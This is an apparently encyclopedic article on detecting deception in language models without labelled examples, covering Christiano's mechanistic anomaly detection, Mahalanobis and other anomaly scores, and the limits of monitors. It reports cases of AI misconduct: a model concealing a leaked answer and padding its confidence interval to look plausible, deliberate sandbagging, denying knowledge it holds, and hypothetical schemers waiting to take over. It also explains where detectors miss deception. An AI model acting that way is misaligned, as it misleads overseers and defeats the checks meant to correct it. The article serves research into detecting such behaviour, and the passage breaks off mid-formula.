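# Detecting deception in language models without labelled examples: anomaly and complexity measures

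## What it means to look for deception without labelled examples

Detecting deception in a language model means using its text or internal computation to tell when it is misleading someone in pursuit of a goal. Most detectors learn from examples that people have labelled deceptive or honest. A label-free detector has no examples labelled deceptive, so it flags outputs whose internal activity differs from that behind trusted outputs, or looks unusually complex, uncertain or effortful. Interest in such detectors comes mostly from AI safety researchers' worry about scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as a model pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. In controlled tests developed with Apollo Research, OpenAI found behaviour consistent with scheming across frontier models.

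Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview describes a case of concealment. An early version of the model was asked to estimate a quantity and told not to read certain database records that contained the answer. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it got it. Although it knew the exact figure, it widened the confidence interval, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read only the submission would have seen a good estimate with a sensible margin of error.

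### Deception, lies and honest errors

The number in that submission was correct, but the model included a margin that expressed uncertainty it did not have, and it did not disclose where the number came from. Both were misleading, and checking the answer against the truth would not have caught either.

For a detector, deception means producing output that misleads someone in service of a goal, rather than by mistake. A lie is a statement the model makes while believing it false. A model can deceive without lying by leaving something out, and a lie in this sense need not deceive a reader who knows it is fiction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They exclude mistakes, hallucinations and falsehoods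 told without deceptive intent.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) aim to detect lying, and they require that the model know it is lying in the same context where it lies. They trained one model to secretly believe that its user is female. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model uses feminine word forms. When the user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows, but answers that it has no information.

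An honest error, such as a hallucination, is a false output that the model does not represent as false. If the model in the database case had never seen the answer and had got its interval wrong through bad arithmetic, the reader would have been just as misinformed, but nothing in the model would have corresponded to hiding anything.

Plain obedience is harder to separate from deception, because the text can be identical. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, describes two experiments on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might give away dangerous information. The model did so, though it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In the other, nobody told the model to answer wrongly. It had the goal of advancing mathematical research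 and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its score fell, and it stated in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A researcher whom Robert Wiblin interviewed described a setting in which models were not given a goal either. They discovered that they would lose their mathematical ability if they did well, and reasoned that they would deliberately get six of ten easy questions wrong, to look realistic.

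Some researchers define deception without reference to intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls a signal deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. This avoids arguments about whether a model can intend anything. But the definition is of limited help to someone reading activations, because the receiver's belief and action lie outside the model, and the last condition still requires knowing what the model believes.

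### What a detector reads, and how to score it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers the network computes along the way, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them, usually with labels.

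From the list at the top of the stack the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. A model that gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. High entropy shows that the model could continue in several ways. Sometimes that reflects doubt about a fact, and sometimes only that a sentence has several natural wordings.

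A detector combines these quantities into one score per output and flags the output when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive outputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest outputs it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

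A detector with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. Cooney and colleagues tested an existing probe on models they had trained to lie, setting the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies exceeded it. The median AUROC was 0.75, meaning the probe tended to rank lies above honest answers. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through, was 0.52, which is close to chance. The most likely explanation is that a threshold taken from ordinary replies was wrong for these models and questions.

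The timing of the score also matters. Online detection scores an output before it takes effect, so the system can stop it, but the computation has to be quick and can use only what the model has produced so far. Offline detection scores stored transcripts afterwards, which leaves time for slower methods and human review, but the harm may already have happened.

Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview's training offline by sampling transcripts and measuring how strongly they activated internal features that it had matched to concepts such as deception. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Another model then grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic discarded the groups in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest. So even features chosen for their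 connection to deception activated on plenty of innocent text.

### Why labels are scarce

Anthropic could call its case a cover-up because the model had written out its reasoning and the internal features supported the same conclusion. Without that evidence, an overseer has only a number and an interval. The overseer can check the number but has no record of why the model chose the interval.

Observers have to infer whether a person or animal intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two helps to predict the third. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens doors. An observer can test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is visibly sceptical. A language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt, and in a plain conversation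 its only actions are to produce more text. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably carrying out a trained reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.

Researchers therefore tend to create their examples by prompting, and a prompt can change more than they intend. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" is an honest error, and a dataset that marks it as a lie is wrong. They also gave Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, a virology question from a user who claimed that the right answer would let them build a bioweapon and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma often gave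 a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which would be strange if it were trying to deceive the user.

Deception that a model is instructed to produce may also differ internally from deception it produces spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated the two in replies from two Llama models. Spontaneous deception accounted for 271 of 2,979 deceptive replies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model. The detectors distinguished instructed deception from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but the range for spontaneous deception was 0.53 to 0.72. Because more than 90% of the deceptive replies were instructed, the pooled result alone would have suggested that the detectors worked well.

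Lies that a model is trained to tell also differ from lies it is instructed to tell. When Cooney and colleagues moved from prompted lies to their trained models, the median balanced accuracy of two earlier detectors fell from 0.85 to about chance. Their own probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Training may not explain all of this decline. The two earlier detectors also failed when a model was only prompted to keep the secret about the user's gender, so that kind of lie was enough to make them fail without any fine-tuning. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which makes fine-tuning the more likely cause of its decline.

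Natural examples of deception are slow to collect. When *Rift* (2026), a paper on detecting lies without labels, applied social pressure alone to a Qwen model, the model gave way on 1 of 27 facts it knew. Sandbagging is also hard to identify, because a wrong answer doesn't prove it unless we know the model could have answered correctly. *Propensities Please* (2026) warns a model that too many correct answers will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. It counts a wrong answer as sandbagging only if the same model solved the same task without the warning and a second model, after reading the whole transcript including the reasoning, judges the error deliberate. Neither check is available for tasks at the limit of the model's ability or for models whose reasoning nobody can read.

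*The Point of No Return* (2026) argues that most datasets attach a single label to a finished output, often based on constructed examples or noisy human judgement. It instead labels many continuations of the same opening text without asking people to judge them, in environments that give the model a strategic incentive to deceive rather than an instruction to lie. It remains unclear how far results from designed incentives carry over to deployed systems. Every dataset also faces some circularity because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a form of lie detection. Detectors can therefore be tested only on lies that someone already had some way to identify.

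### Degrees of supervision

The most direct way to supervise a deception detector is to train it on labelled examples from the setting where it will run. For instance, developers might train it on conversations that someone has marked as truthful or deceptive, then use it on similar conversations.

A builder with less labelled data can borrow contrast pairs from another setting. These are matched examples that differ mainly in honesty. The older probe that Cooney and colleagues tested learns from simple factual statements that follow a system prompt encouraging either honesty or deception. Builders hope that whatever separates these two conditions will also separate sincere reports from misleading ones in other settings. Anthropic also used contrast pairs to find the features it monitored.

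A builder may instead have only a trusted set, examples on which the model is assumed to behave normally. Mechanistic anomaly detection addresses this situation, which the Alignment Research Center studies theoretically and others study experimentally. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the setup as a model, a collection of trusted inputs, and a stream of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The builder may look at untrusted inputs in advance but does not know which are anomalous, since with those labels the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

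In the most extreme case, only unlabelled outputs are available. *Rift* claims to work in this setting, using a score that is meant to rise when a model's internal processing is in conflict. It reports that the score correctly identified the lie in every configuration tried. However, identifying which response is the lie assumes that there is one, and a monitor watching a deployed model cannot assume this.

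A detector counts as label-free if it uses only a trusted set or unlabelled outputs, but not if it uses contrast pairs, even when nobody has labelled an output in the setting where it runs. A trusted set is still a form of supervision, because somebody has vouched for every example in it. If the model was deceiving in some of those examples, the detector will treat deception as normal behaviour. Tuning can also introduce labels. Cooney and colleagues chose the layer for their probes by trying several on a validation set of known lies, which is fair for a supervised method. Choosing the layer for an anomaly score in the same way also uses labels, even if the score itself is computed without them.

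### The steps in order

The builder of a label-free detector must start with an assumption about what should differ inside the model when it deceives. For the leaked answer, the assumption might be that a model computes something different when it works out a margin of error from its own estimate than when it invents one to disguise an exact figure. The builder then collects trusted data, perhaps a few thousand runs of similar tasks on databases that don't contain the answer. Each new run gets a score, for instance the distance between its activations and those of the trusted runs.

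A high score at this point means only that the run is unusual. The run with the leak also contained a debugging detour and an oversized search result, and either could raise the score without any dishonesty. The builder has to rule out such causes before setting a threshold, for example by scoring runs in which an equally broad search returned harmless records. The builder can then set the threshold using trusted runs that weren't used to build the score, and decide how many false alarms the reviewers can tolerate. Finally, testing the score requires at least some runs in which independent evidence establishes what the model knew, such as a log showing the answer in the search results. Even with such a log, the tester still has to infer why the model made the interval so wide.

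## What a detector has to assume about deception

A high anomaly score is evidence of deception only if the model works differently when it deceives than it does on trusted examples. Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for expecting this difference in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows instead of what will look right to people.

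### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras pointing at it, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. An AI system could guard the diamond by using this model to choose plans after which the cameras should still show it. The danger is that the system chooses a plan in which the diamond is gone but the cameras still show one, because somebody tampered with them or put a fake in its place.

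The argument starts from situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there. In the model's predictions for these situations, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from different camera angles match, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from frame to frame. This pattern is too orderly to be a coincidence, so something about the model must explain it.

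Christiano wants an explanation in terms of the model's weights and the kinds of input it receives. He sets aside the answer that training pushed the model to match reality, because after training the weights alone determine what the model does. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the picture stays the same between frames because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

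Now the model receives a new input and again predicts a diamond on camera, but a robber has taken the diamond between two frames and left a fake that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation no longer applies, because the atoms did not stay in place. The picture stayed the same only because the robber studied the diamond and copied it. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the replica were correct to the last atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. Christiano suggests that if a robber could act so that the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, we could reasonably define that as not stealing it.

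The proposed test is therefore to find the normal reason for the model's behavior on trusted examples and check whether it also explains the model's behavior on a new example. This doesn't require a list of possible tricks in advance. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, the test concerns how the model handles an input rather than how strange the input is. These can differ, since a model can handle a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

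Christiano extends the argument to a deceptive model. In his second example, a model trained to predict videos has a hidden goal of making as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same knowledge of the world. But in training the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment they vary with its strategy. Christiano hopes that a detector could pick up this difference.

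### What it means to explain a regularity

Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave a numerical example in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time, and both report one 50% of the time because a real diamond sets off both sensors. If we assumed the sensors were independent, we would expect both to report a diamond only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Adding the fact that a real diamond sets off both raises the estimate to the correct 50%.

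The Center calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and it gives an estimate that later arguments can revise. It is deliberately weaker than a proof, because nobody expects to prove that a large network represents objects as permanent. In the Center's notation, G(X | π) is the estimate of a quantity X given an argument π. For the sensors, X is how often both report a diamond, and π is the fact that they share a cause.

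For a real network, π would be far too long for anyone to write or read. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proposes to learn it by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains the network, while training is still going on. The argument would take the form of features φ₁, …, φₘ, each perhaps a simple function of the weights and other features. If the network N earns a high average reward R on its inputs, a good set of features would make the estimate

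G(E[R(x, N(x))] | φ₁, …, φₘ)

correctly high. A detector could then check whether the features that account for the high average also account for the reward on one particular input.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives two reasons to use this indirect method instead of simply running the network many times. What holds on one kind of input may not hold on another, and if a network misbehaves with probability p, observers may need on the order of 1/p samples to see it happen. Seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a billion runs may therefore take about a billion runs.

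The formal work has made progress, though mostly on problems that come before anomaly detection. It now centres on the matching sampling principle, which the talk *Low probability estimation* presents as a conjecture that whatever one can estimate by random sampling, one can estimate at least as well from the structure of the computation. Michael Winer described the state of the research in 2026 in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, the Center has an algorithm that calculates how the statistics of random (Gaussian) inputs change from layer to layer, and so estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does. However, its accuracy is an average over random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Winer writes that the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem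 in which the network has the kind of structure that training produces.

He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He says nobody has turned the hope behind it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. Christiano, who returned that year as the Center's executive director, is more hopeful about explanations in general. In *Returning to ARC* he says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at less than even. He gives the Center's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the programme fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

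### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that his main worry is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did. An explanation of the network must either accept this as a brute fact or include the history of American politics. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" is also accepted as a brute fact, the explanation will never reveal whether the model behaves nicely only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Matolcsi did not see how to determine which facts can safely be left unexplained.

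Trying to explain everything can also lead a search to explanations the model never used. For example, a model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the link between them. A search rewarded for better explanations could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception.

Matolcsi also worries about explanations that refer to goals. We explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there, and we can hardly avoid such explanations in a world full of agents. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras.

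One reply to the post argued that training somehow settles which facts a model should memorise and which it should derive, and that a search for explanations run in parallel could sort facts the same way. The search would then not treat deception as a basic fact, since for the model it is a calculated strategy. Matolcsi answered that training only has to find a model that performs well, and such a model may still scheme, whereas the explanation search would have to expose scheming reliably even when this did not help explain the model's performance.

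A researcher who had returned to the Center gave a more definite answer in 2026. The Center no longer accepts brute facts about the computation itself, only about data from outside it. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, and a tiny part of the model represents it. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model, so a search that prefers simple facts would not adopt it as a starting point. This answers the problem of the line better than the Center did in 2025, but it commits the Center to explaining everything a network computes, and the researcher concedes in the same reply that this moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. Another researcher at the Center accepted that no realistic application can avoid facts about the data, and named false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections they found most serious.

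### The assumption, and deception inside the trusted set

Detector builders don't yet have such explanations, so they substitute something they can measure, such as a distance between activations, and keep Christiano's assumption about what the measurement reveals. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes normal mechanisms as consistent with the trusted set and anomalous ones as absent from it. There is no generally accepted definition of "mechanism", and Erik calls finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. The available tools don't provide one either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that current methods for breaking activations into parts identify which learned features are active, whereas mechanisms lie in the network's parameters.

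Real trusted sets are never completely clean, so the assumption has to allow for processes that are rare as well as absent. A process is rare if it accounts for no more than a small share ε of the behaviour in question on the trusted set. The assumption is that *every deceptive output depends on at least one process that is rare or absent in the trusted set*. A detector will miss any deception that violates this assumption. To be useful, it also needs honest outputs to depend on common processes, because it will flag any that don't.

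Christiano proposes a rule for choosing what to flag when the trusted set may contain some deception. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which account for shares p₁, …, p_N of the trusted cases. The builder does not know which reasons are bad but believes that together they account for less than ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The rule flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it. When the reasons are fully separate, the rule flags every case whose reason has a share of ε or less.

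Suppose, using invented numbers, that nobody attempts a robbery in 90% of trusted cases, a lock stops the robber in 7%, a guard does so in 2.9%, and tampering accounts for the remaining 0.1%. With ε at 0.2%, the rule flags only the tampering. Now suppose that tampering rises to 4%, while the guard accounts for 2.5% and the lock for 6.5%. If the builder leaves ε at 0.2%, the tampering passes as normal. To flag it, the builder must raise ε above 4%, say to 5%, and the rule then flags the honest guard too.

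So the method weakens as deception becomes more common, even if the builder knows roughly how common it is. If a thousand honest reasons each had a share of 0.09%, they would all fall below a threshold of 0.1%. Christiano makes the same point with a billion equally important reasons and an ε of one in a billion. He adds that the rule works only if reasons can be left out one at a time, like the terms of a sum. If an explanation could leave out any individual case, then for every new input some plausible explanation would fail, and the detector would flag everything.

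Deception can also become common gradually. Xu describes taking a flagged system offline and retraining it, and treating anything that appeared in the clean data as an approved mechanism. A builder who keeps adding unflagged outputs to the trusted set will approve any lies the detector missed, and each one will make later lies of the same kind look more normal.

Some deception is in the trusted set from the start because the system can't behave any other way. Smith and colleagues borrow a classification of animal deception in which the lowest level is passive, as with a stick insect, whose body misleads predators throughout its life. If training has made a model in every answer sound more confident than it is, the process responsible runs throughout the trusted set, and a new overconfident answer won't stand out.

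### A model that is always checking

Filan raised a harder case with Xu. Suppose that every time the model acts, it recalls a plan to behave well until day 50 and then take over. It checks the date on day 3 and behaves well, then runs the same check on day 50 and takes over. The model was scheming all along, so it is not obvious that anything new happens on day 50.

Xu replied that a good explanation of the model's behaviour in training would have to mention the check. Someone who inspected the model would see that it was prepared to kill everyone, and would want to know why it never did. Training never reached day 50, so the check always gave the same result. That constant result is part of the normal reason for the good behaviour. When the result changes, that reason no longer holds, and the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the model will do next.

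This reply works only if the detector is sensitive to the result of the check. The same parts of the network may be active on day 3 and on day 50, so a score that recorded only which parts were active could miss the change. The result must also have been the same throughout the trusted set, because "yes" would be a familiar answer if the model had already found a few harmless chances to get away with something there.

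Xu acknowledged that treating every changed constant as an anomaly produces false positives. Most things that stay fixed throughout a trusted set have nothing to do with deception. For example, a model that has only run before the end of 2023 has a constant representing that fact, and it will look anomalous when the constant changes in January 2024.

Filan then made the objection more general. Someone learning chess starts thinking about tempo and position for the first time, yet one could say they are reasoning in the same broad way as always. A description loose enough to count chess as normal may also fit a model that has always been waiting until it can take over, and now can. Xu called this an extremely valid objection and gave the example of a meteor heading for Earth. We would want an AI system to respond in a new and inventive way, but we would also want an alarm if it used the distraction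 to start a rebellion.

### Honest behaviour that is also new

Xu divides the problem by whether new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. If they do, he argues, a detector can flag everything that is absent from the trusted cases without raising too many alarms. A process that never appeared in a million trusted cases probably occurs not much more than once in a million, so alarms should be about that rare, and more data will make them rarer.

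The argument is sound for any single process, but honest behaviour may involve many rare ones. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next sample will be of an unseen kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If 10,000 processes each appeared once in a million trusted outputs, about 1% of new outputs would involve an unseen process. Filan made a similar point with the example of an AI journalist covering a failed coup in Russia that had no precedent in its data. Xu hoped that the journalist would still describe what it saw in the usual way, as a model that has learned addition uses the same method on larger numbers. The detector should then raise an alarm only if the journalist began to invent the news. Whether real networks reuse their methods this consistently is an empirical question.

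The assumption is less likely to hold when conditions change. Christiano describes a model whose trusted data contains no robberies. The diamond can later appear safe because the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. Both reasons are new, and he accepts that the detector may work "too well" and treat a creative defence with as much suspicion as tampering.

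Xu's suggested repair uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On the trusted set, the two agree because the diamond is there. Both sensors fail together so rarely that an explanation can leave out that coincidence and still cover nearly everything. If a robber interferes with both sensors, an explanation can account for each reading separately without accounting for their agreement, and that mismatch raises the alarm. If a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, any explanation of the separate readings has to include the fact that it is safe, which also accounts for their agreement, so there is no alarm. Xu writes that the diamond should be there "for any reason" but appear on camera "for the normal reason".

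For a language model, the corresponding aim would be to monitor only the step from what it believes to what it reports, however unusual the route by which it reached those beliefs. The detector would flag a model that finds an answer and reports something else, but not one that solves a problem in a new way and states its answer. That step is hard to find. When Xu proposed monitoring only part of a system, Filan objected that locating the part inside a network trained as a whole looks very much like the original problem of identifying mechanisms. Christiano wrote that the Center had mostly set the two-sensor method aside until it knew more about how explanations work.

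### Whether deceptive outputs have anything in common

The argument so far depends only on deceptive processes differing from normal ones, not on their resembling each other. A probe trained on labelled lies requires a stronger assumption because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it can generalise only if some consistent mechanism operates whenever the model lies or deceives. They compare this with interrogation, where any success depends on the stress that often accompanies lying, though some people can lie calmly.

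Detection would be easiest if a feature inside the model always activated when the model deceived. The feature might help cause the deception or be a side effect of it. One useful side effect would be a feature that distinguished true statements from false ones, whoever made them, because it would reveal when the model was asserting something it represented as false. Such a feature would be less useful against a model that misled people by leaving things out.

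According to Smith and colleagues, current models have a different shared mechanism: they reliably write out their deceptive intent and struggle to carry out complicated plans without doing so. A monitor can therefore look for that intent in the written reasoning, but this helps little with models that can plan without writing the plan down.

Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms of deception to rely on separate, purpose-built mechanisms. In one of their examples, a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities more critically. It may be planning to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a reflex for harsher wording, which they think more likely.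 If it is a reflex, the model's internal process may have nothing in common with that of a model deliberately failing a test, even though both are called deception. Probes do often fail to carry over from one kind of deception to another.

The variety of deceptive processes is not in itself an obstacle for a detector that looks for departures from a trusted set. The detector can flag two unrelated processes for different reasons if neither appears in the set. Variety matters much more for complexity scores, which assume that deception generally has a common side effect, such as conflict or extra effort. A well-practised deceptive reflex might take no extra effort, so a score that relies on effort could miss it.

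Smith and colleagues' hardest cases are a problem for both kinds of detector. They imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored answers, some of which an observer would call deceptive. Looking up a lie is the same operation as looking up the truth, so the model's internals contain no pattern that would predict further lies. No real model could store enough answers to work this way. Their more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. Its search may often produce discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though nothing in the program represents a discovered attack. A general planning process could likewise produce honest answers when honesty serves the goal and lies when it doesn't, using the same procedure for both. Smith and colleagues doubt that current language models work exactly like this, but suggest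 that a model reasoning in hidden activations instead of words might come closer.

The best argument for the assumption applies even to such a planner. If a model answers honestly throughout a large trusted set and deceives on a new input, something in its computation must have changed to produce the lie. Erik argues that, for a model that waits for its chance, the change is that it now thinks it can succeed, which it never thought in training. The model needs to make this judgement, because if it couldn't tell good opportunities from bad ones, it would deceive at a bad one and be exposed. The detector can also raise some false alarms. Christiano notes that for deceptive models, unlike the vault, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people look more closely.

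But the same reasoning shows that something must also change whenever an honest model does anything new. A difference is therefore almost certain to exist, which tells us little about whether a detector can use it. The assumption requires a way of describing the computation that counts recognising a chance to get away with something as a new process, but doesn't count starting a game of chess as one. Christiano and Xu give reasons to hope that such a description exists, but nobody has produced one for a trained language model. Erik proceeds without a definition, building test cases in which people can agree that the mechanism differs, such as backdoors, and seeing which scores detect the difference. He warns that the cases simple enough to have known answers may all be too unlike real deception. In many backdoor tests, for instance, the model was explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas a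 scheming model would misbehave for the first time when it mattered.

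## Measuring how far activations depart from trusted examples

A builder needs a set of trusted examples to measure how far a new output's activations depart from trusted ones. The builder then chooses the layer and token position at which to read the model, the features to take from that point, and a scoring rule that turns those features into one number.

### Choosing what to compare

Ideally, the trusted outputs match the new ones in everything except honesty. In the leaked-answer example, they would also contain a debugging detour.

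The best layer for detection varies between models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the backdoor signal in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its detector therefore scores every layer and combines the results, which also removes the need for labels to choose a layer.

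Many detectors use the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question. This allows an alarm before the model writes anything, but it can't reveal a decision that the model makes halfway through a long answer. Averaging the activations over the whole answer includes these later decisions, but may hide a brief signal. If only 5 tokens out of 500 carry the signal, averaging shrinks it a hundredfold. Activations from trusted and new outputs need to be selected and averaged in the same way, since activations at a full stop differ from activations at a number for reasons unrelated to honesty.

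The simplest features are the activations themselves, usually from the residual stream. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses the change from one layer to the next. Other detectors first convert the activations into a different set of features, or estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer.

### Mahalanobis distance

The most common scoring rule measures an activation's distance from the average trusted activation, adjusted for how much trusted activations vary in each direction. A departure is more surprising in a direction where they hardly vary than in one where they vary a lot.

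The builder computes the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The squared distance would be x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25. The point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while (0, 2) has 4/0.25 = 16. Both points lie 2 units from the mean, but 2 units is one standard deviation along the first axis and four along the second. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that the most revealing anomalies appear in directions where clean inputs vary little.

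Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they would normally rise and fall together. The squared distance of (1, 1) would be about 1.05, and that of (1, −1) would be 20. Some detectors use a simpler version, diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. It gives both points a squared distance of 2, so it doesn't detect that (1, −1) is more unusual.

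The shortcut is appealing because real activations have so many coordinates. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 per layer, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the builder has only a thousand trusted examples, the matrix has no inverse, because there are thousands of directions in which the examples don't vary at all. A common remedy, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses in its Mahalanobis baseline, is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. With λ = 1, the squared distances in the first example become 4/5 = 0.8 and 4/1.25 = 3.2, so the second point's squared distance is 4 times the first's, down from 16 times. A large λ suppresses the low-variance directions where the signal may lie, and a small one lets noise in those directions dominate. The best value is hard to choose without labelled examples.

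Even with a perfectly estimated covariance matrix, ordinary variation across thousands of directions can hide a strong signal in one. If the trusted activations follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of five standard deviations in a single direction adds only 25 to the squared distance.

### Other scoring rules

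Mahalanobis distance also assumes that trusted activations form one cluster. If they form two, say one for arithmetic and one for translation, the mean may fall in the empty space between them, and an activation there would get a low score despite resembling neither cluster. Local outlier factor avoids this by comparing each new activation with its nearest trusted neighbours. It estimates the density of trusted activations around the new one and around each neighbour, then divides the neighbours' average density by the new activation's. A score near 1 is ordinary. If the trusted points in one cluster are about 0.1 apart, a new point 0.5 away from them scores about 5, but the same gap would be ordinary in a cluster whose points are 1 apart.

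An autoencoder is a small network that compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it. The builder trains it on trusted activations and uses the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the anomaly score, on the assumption that it will rebuild unfamiliar activations badly. The simplest version is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance and discards the rest. In the first two-dimensional example, PCA that kept only the first axis would give (20, 0) an error of zero, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100. An activation can therefore lie far outside the trusted range and still have a low error if it fits the directions or patterns the autoencoder has learned.

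The baselines in *Local Sparsity* include two more ways to draw a boundary around safe activations. A one-class support vector machine learns a surface that separates them from everything else. The other method trains a small network to map safe activations close to a fixed point, then scores each new activation by the squared distance between the network's output and that point.

A normalising flow tries to learn the whole distribution. It is a reversible function f that turns complicated activations into variables z with a simple known distribution. The density of an activation is then

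log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space near x. A low density counts as anomalous.

Sparse autoencoders express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, so that unusual behaviour would involve unusual concepts. A detector can count the features that are active on a new output but were never active on the trusted set. A small trusted set raises this count because it leaves out many harmless concepts as well.

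These rules can all score an output as soon as it arrives. If the builder can wait for a batch of unlabelled outputs, two further rules become available. The likelihood ratio fits one normal distribution to the trusted activations and another to the new batch, then asks which fits each output better. The logarithm of the ratio is

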